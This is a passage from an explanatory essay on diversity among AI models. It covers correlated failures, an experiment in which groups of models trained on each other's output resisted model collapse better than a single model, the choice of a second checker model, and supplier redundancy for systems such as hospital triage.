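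With *q* = 5% and *ρ* = 1%, three models are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. Three models trained on separate datasets of the original size would all be wrong only 0.0125% of the time. Making a method this stable also takes a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually recommend collecting more data and giving each model its own part. Even with a fixed amount of data, two weaker models trained on separate halves can be less likely to fail together than one model trained on everything and used twice. These results apply to idealised learning problems, and separate fine-tuning data may do less for language models that share a base model.

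### Models that learn from one another

Splitting training data among several models can also slow *model collapse*, the gradual decline in which a model that learns repeatedly from its own output loses rare information and repeats its mistakes. As models write more of the text on the web, developers increasingly train new models on the output of old ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, by Hodel and West, describes a December 2025 experiment that tested whether several models resist this decline better than one.

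Hodel and West started with identical copies of a small model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training on its share, each model wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally again, and trained the models on it. They did this for ten rounds and measured how well the models still predicted real Wikipedia text.

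A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but then declined quickly. A group of 16 models started badly, since each had only a sixteenth of the data, and improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four did best. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and this pattern continued in a longer run of 20 rounds. So some diversity slowed the decline, but too much left each model weak for most of the experiment.

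Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output, while another model's output may contain information it has lost. With a larger model and more data, the single model collapsed faster and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the decline but hardly changed the best number.

The experiment used models with at most about 350 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models have, and very little human text after the first round. Real developers filter their data and keep adding human-written text. Splitting the data also gives each model less to learn from, which mixes the effect of diversity with the effect of smaller datasets. Hodel and West report that smaller datasets alone don't explain their results. In some variations that created diversity in other ways, such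 as by combining two model families, the single model lost even its early advantage.

The experiment supports keeping some models that learn from different sources, but it doesn't show how many the world needs. A new developer would add little of the variety that helped in the experiment if it distilled its model from the same teacher model as everyone else, but it might add a lot if it trained on records or languages the others lack.

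### What kind of diversity is worth paying for

Diversity is the wrong investment for preventing harms that a single model can cause. If five independent models each fail 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. To bring that down to 10%, each would have to fail only about 2% of the time. Spending on testing, security and access limits does more to reduce that risk than spending on a sixth design.

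Diversity is useful in a second checker when it helps catch errors the first one misses. Suppose the first model misses 10% of errors. A second model from the same family also misses 10% overall, but it misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, so 6% of all errors escape both. An unrelated model misses 20% overall but only 30% of the errors that got past the first, so only 3% escape both. The unrelated model is the better second checker, even though it is less accurate on its own. Without measurements of how many of the first model's missed errors each candidate also misses, the more accurate model is usually the safer choice.

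Judging by the coding experiments, using different models helps more than using different prompts or programming languages. Adding a different kind of check may help even more. Gradient Institute suggests combining human review and fixed rules with models that have different training histories, and accepts that this can reduce efficiency and consistency. For example, a program that rejects any prescription above the maximum dose won't repeat a language model's error about the drug, and if the rule is wrong, it is probably wrong for a different reason.

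Backup models need different suppliers wherever a single failure could stop them all. Two models from different developers provide little backup if both run in the same data centre, or if one company fine-tuned both from the same base. Users also need a safe fallback for when every model is down, as the railways had when they turned the signals red.

Firms may invest too little in model diversity, because part of the protection it provides goes to others. If every hospital in a region picks the model that is best for its own patients, they may all pick the same one and lose it on the same day. A health authority could pay some hospitals to use a different model for emergency triage, where patients can't wait for a repair, and let them all use the best one for discharge letters.
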